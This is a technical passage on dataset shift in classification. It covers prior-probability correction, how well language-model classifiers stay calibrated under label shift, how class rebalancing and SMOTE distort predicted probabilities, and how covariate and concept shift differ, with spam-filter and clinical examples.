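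Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of one class varied. When that class made up 10% of the cases, the network classified 90.1% correctly without a correction, 93.6% with the estimated priors and 94.0% with the true ones. When the classes were equally common, the unnecessary correction lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The average estimate for the 10% class was 14.7%, so the procedure didn't fully recover the priors. It relies on the network's probabilities, which were also estimates.

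A language model used as a classifier without being trained on the task has no class priors to start from. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) used the average of the model's predicted probabilities on a set of unlabelled cases in place of these priors. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a user-supplied list, on five public text datasets. To simulate a change in priors, they resampled the test cases of each class to match 50 randomly drawn sets of class frequencies.

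The correction reduced Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.7 points on financial news and by 1.8 points on posts that may contain hate speech. It made no clear difference on the other three collections. On the hate-speech posts, the correction alone lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating the model on labelled cases before correcting the priors lowered it to 0.071. Most of the calibration error was therefore present before the priors changed.

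Jev and two similar models also gave hate speech far too high a probability, 44–58% on average, when it made up 30.9% of the posts. But starting the procedure from the true class frequencies made the calibration worse than no correction. The ratio π′_k/π_k is meant to replace the priors built into the model's probabilities, which differ from the true frequencies.

Iqbal and colleagues also compared Jev with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained on labelled examples of each task. On average over 2,000 simulated changes, Jev's ECE rose by at most one point more than DeBERTa's on any of the five collections. At the same confidence threshold, which accepted 80% of the cases before the change, Jev misclassified 20.5% of the accepted financial texts and DeBERTa misclassified 7.9%. For these moderate changes, how well each model could do the task mattered more than the shift in priors.

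### Balancing the classes on purpose

When a class is rare, practitioners often deliberately change the class priors in the training sample. Undersampling discards cases of the common class, oversampling repeats cases of the rare one, and SMOTE creates artificial rare cases that lie between real ones. By the prior correction, a classifier trained on classes undersampled or oversampled to equal size learns probabilities proportional to P(k|x)/π_k. Choosing the class with the highest of these maximises balanced accuracy, not the proportion of correct answers.

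Logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of the class frequency from each score, reaches the same goal without changing the sample. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, 2020) multiply this logarithm by a factor τ, which is 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, the adjustment with τ = 1 reduced the balanced error rate from 27.2% to 22.6%. The best value of τ reduced it to 19.1%, and Menon and colleagues attribute this difference to the poor calibration of neural networks.

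| Method | Chooses the class with the highest | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, no adjustment | P(k given x) | Error rate with the training priors |
| Sample with balanced classes, or logit adjustment | P(k given x)/π_k | Balanced accuracy |
| Either sample, then correction to the new priors | P′(k given x) | Error rate with the new priors |

In the e-mail example, balancing the classes lowers the probability of spam in group B from 0.60 to 0.40, so the filter labels the group "not spam". This label is best for balanced accuracy but not for the error rate.

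The distorted probabilities are a drawback when people use them as probabilities. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), clinicians use risk models to tell patients how likely a disease or complication is, as well as to make decisions. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a 2022 study of logistic regression in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all led to large overestimates of the probability of the rare class. The three methods ranked cases no better than an uncorrected model did, and improved the balance between the two kinds of mistake only as much as moving the threshold did. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a measure of calibration, so the problem could easily have gone unnoticed.

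Results for methods built from decision trees are more mixed. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. SMOTE raised the ECE by only 0.009, and Liu judged that its better ranking usually outweighed this increase. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset where the common class was 70 times as frequent as the rare one. Liu attributes this mostly to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but the changed priors must also contribute, because the prior correction repaired the probabilities. The same formula did not repair SMOTE's probabilities, because it is valid only if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and artificial cases change that distribution in the rare class.

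### Changed inputs

The distribution of inputs can also change while P(y|x) stays the same at every input. The Bayes classifier then stays the same too, but estimates of P(y|x) may be poor at inputs that were rare in the training data.

Suppose that a sample of 500 messages contains only five from group C, where 20% of messages are spam. There is a probability of about 6% that most of these five are spam, in which case the filter labels the whole group "spam". This mistake adds 0.6 percentage points to the error rate if group C makes up 1% of the mail, but 36 points if its share later rises to 60%. More data from the old source would help, but slowly, since only one message in a hundred comes from group C. Giving these messages 60 times the weight doesn't help much either, because the filter's decision for the group still depends on only five labels.

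More training data of the same kind do not help with inputs that never occur in them. Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression for the risk of death to the temperatures of patients with normal temperatures or fever, and the model learns that risk rises with temperature. It will wrongly give a very low risk for a patient with severe hypothermia at 30 °C, and a million more patients with normal temperatures or fever would only reduce the uncertainty of this estimate. The model family is too limited to fit the full range of temperatures, but the training data do not show this.

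A change in the mix of inputs usually changes the class priors too, but the prior correction is then the wrong remedy. In the earlier example, the proportion of spam fell from 69.5% to 47% when the mix of e-mail changed to 20% from group A, 30% from group B and 50% from group C. A designer who knew only these two proportions and applied the prior correction would lower the probability of spam for group B from 0.60 to 0.37 and wrongly classify its e-mail as not spam.

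The inputs sometimes show which kind of change has happened. If only the priors had changed, the new mail would be a mixture of the old spam and the old good mail in different proportions. A mixture with 20% from group A would have about 37% from group B, but the new mail has 30%, so a change in the priors alone cannot explain the difference. This check requires more possible inputs than classes, and some other kinds of change pass it by chance.

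### Changed class probabilities

If P(y|x) itself changes, the old labels can favour the wrong class. Suppose senders of spam learn to imitate the messages of group C, and the proportion of spam in the group rises from 20% to 70% while the group's share of the mail stays at 20%. The old filter still classifies the group as not spam and is wrong on 70% of it, whereas classifying it as spam would be wrong on 30%. The difference adds 8 points to the overall error rate. The inputs look the same as before, so only newly labelled messages can reveal the change. More labelled messages from the previous year would confirm the old probability of 0.2.

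Such a change can come from a feature that nobody measured, such as the recipients' preferences in the gray mail example. One-third of the recipients considered a certain kind of commercial message to be spam, so the best answer was "not spam". If the service attracts new users and the proportion rises to 60%, the best answer becomes "spam", although the messages are the same and no user has changed their mind. If the filter received each recipient's preference as an input, only the mix of inputs would change, and its answers would remain correct.

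Unlabelled data can still correct for some changes that are broader than a change in the priors but narrower than an arbitrary change in P(y|x). *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) assumes that the probability of a class given a few chosen features has changed, and estimates the change from unlabelled cases with an iterative method like that of Saerens and colleagues. On artificial data and hospital records, this was more accurate than methods that correct only the priors, especially when the overall priors had stayed the same and those methods had nothing to correct. The designer has to choose the features in advance and can't use the unlabelled cases to check that choice.
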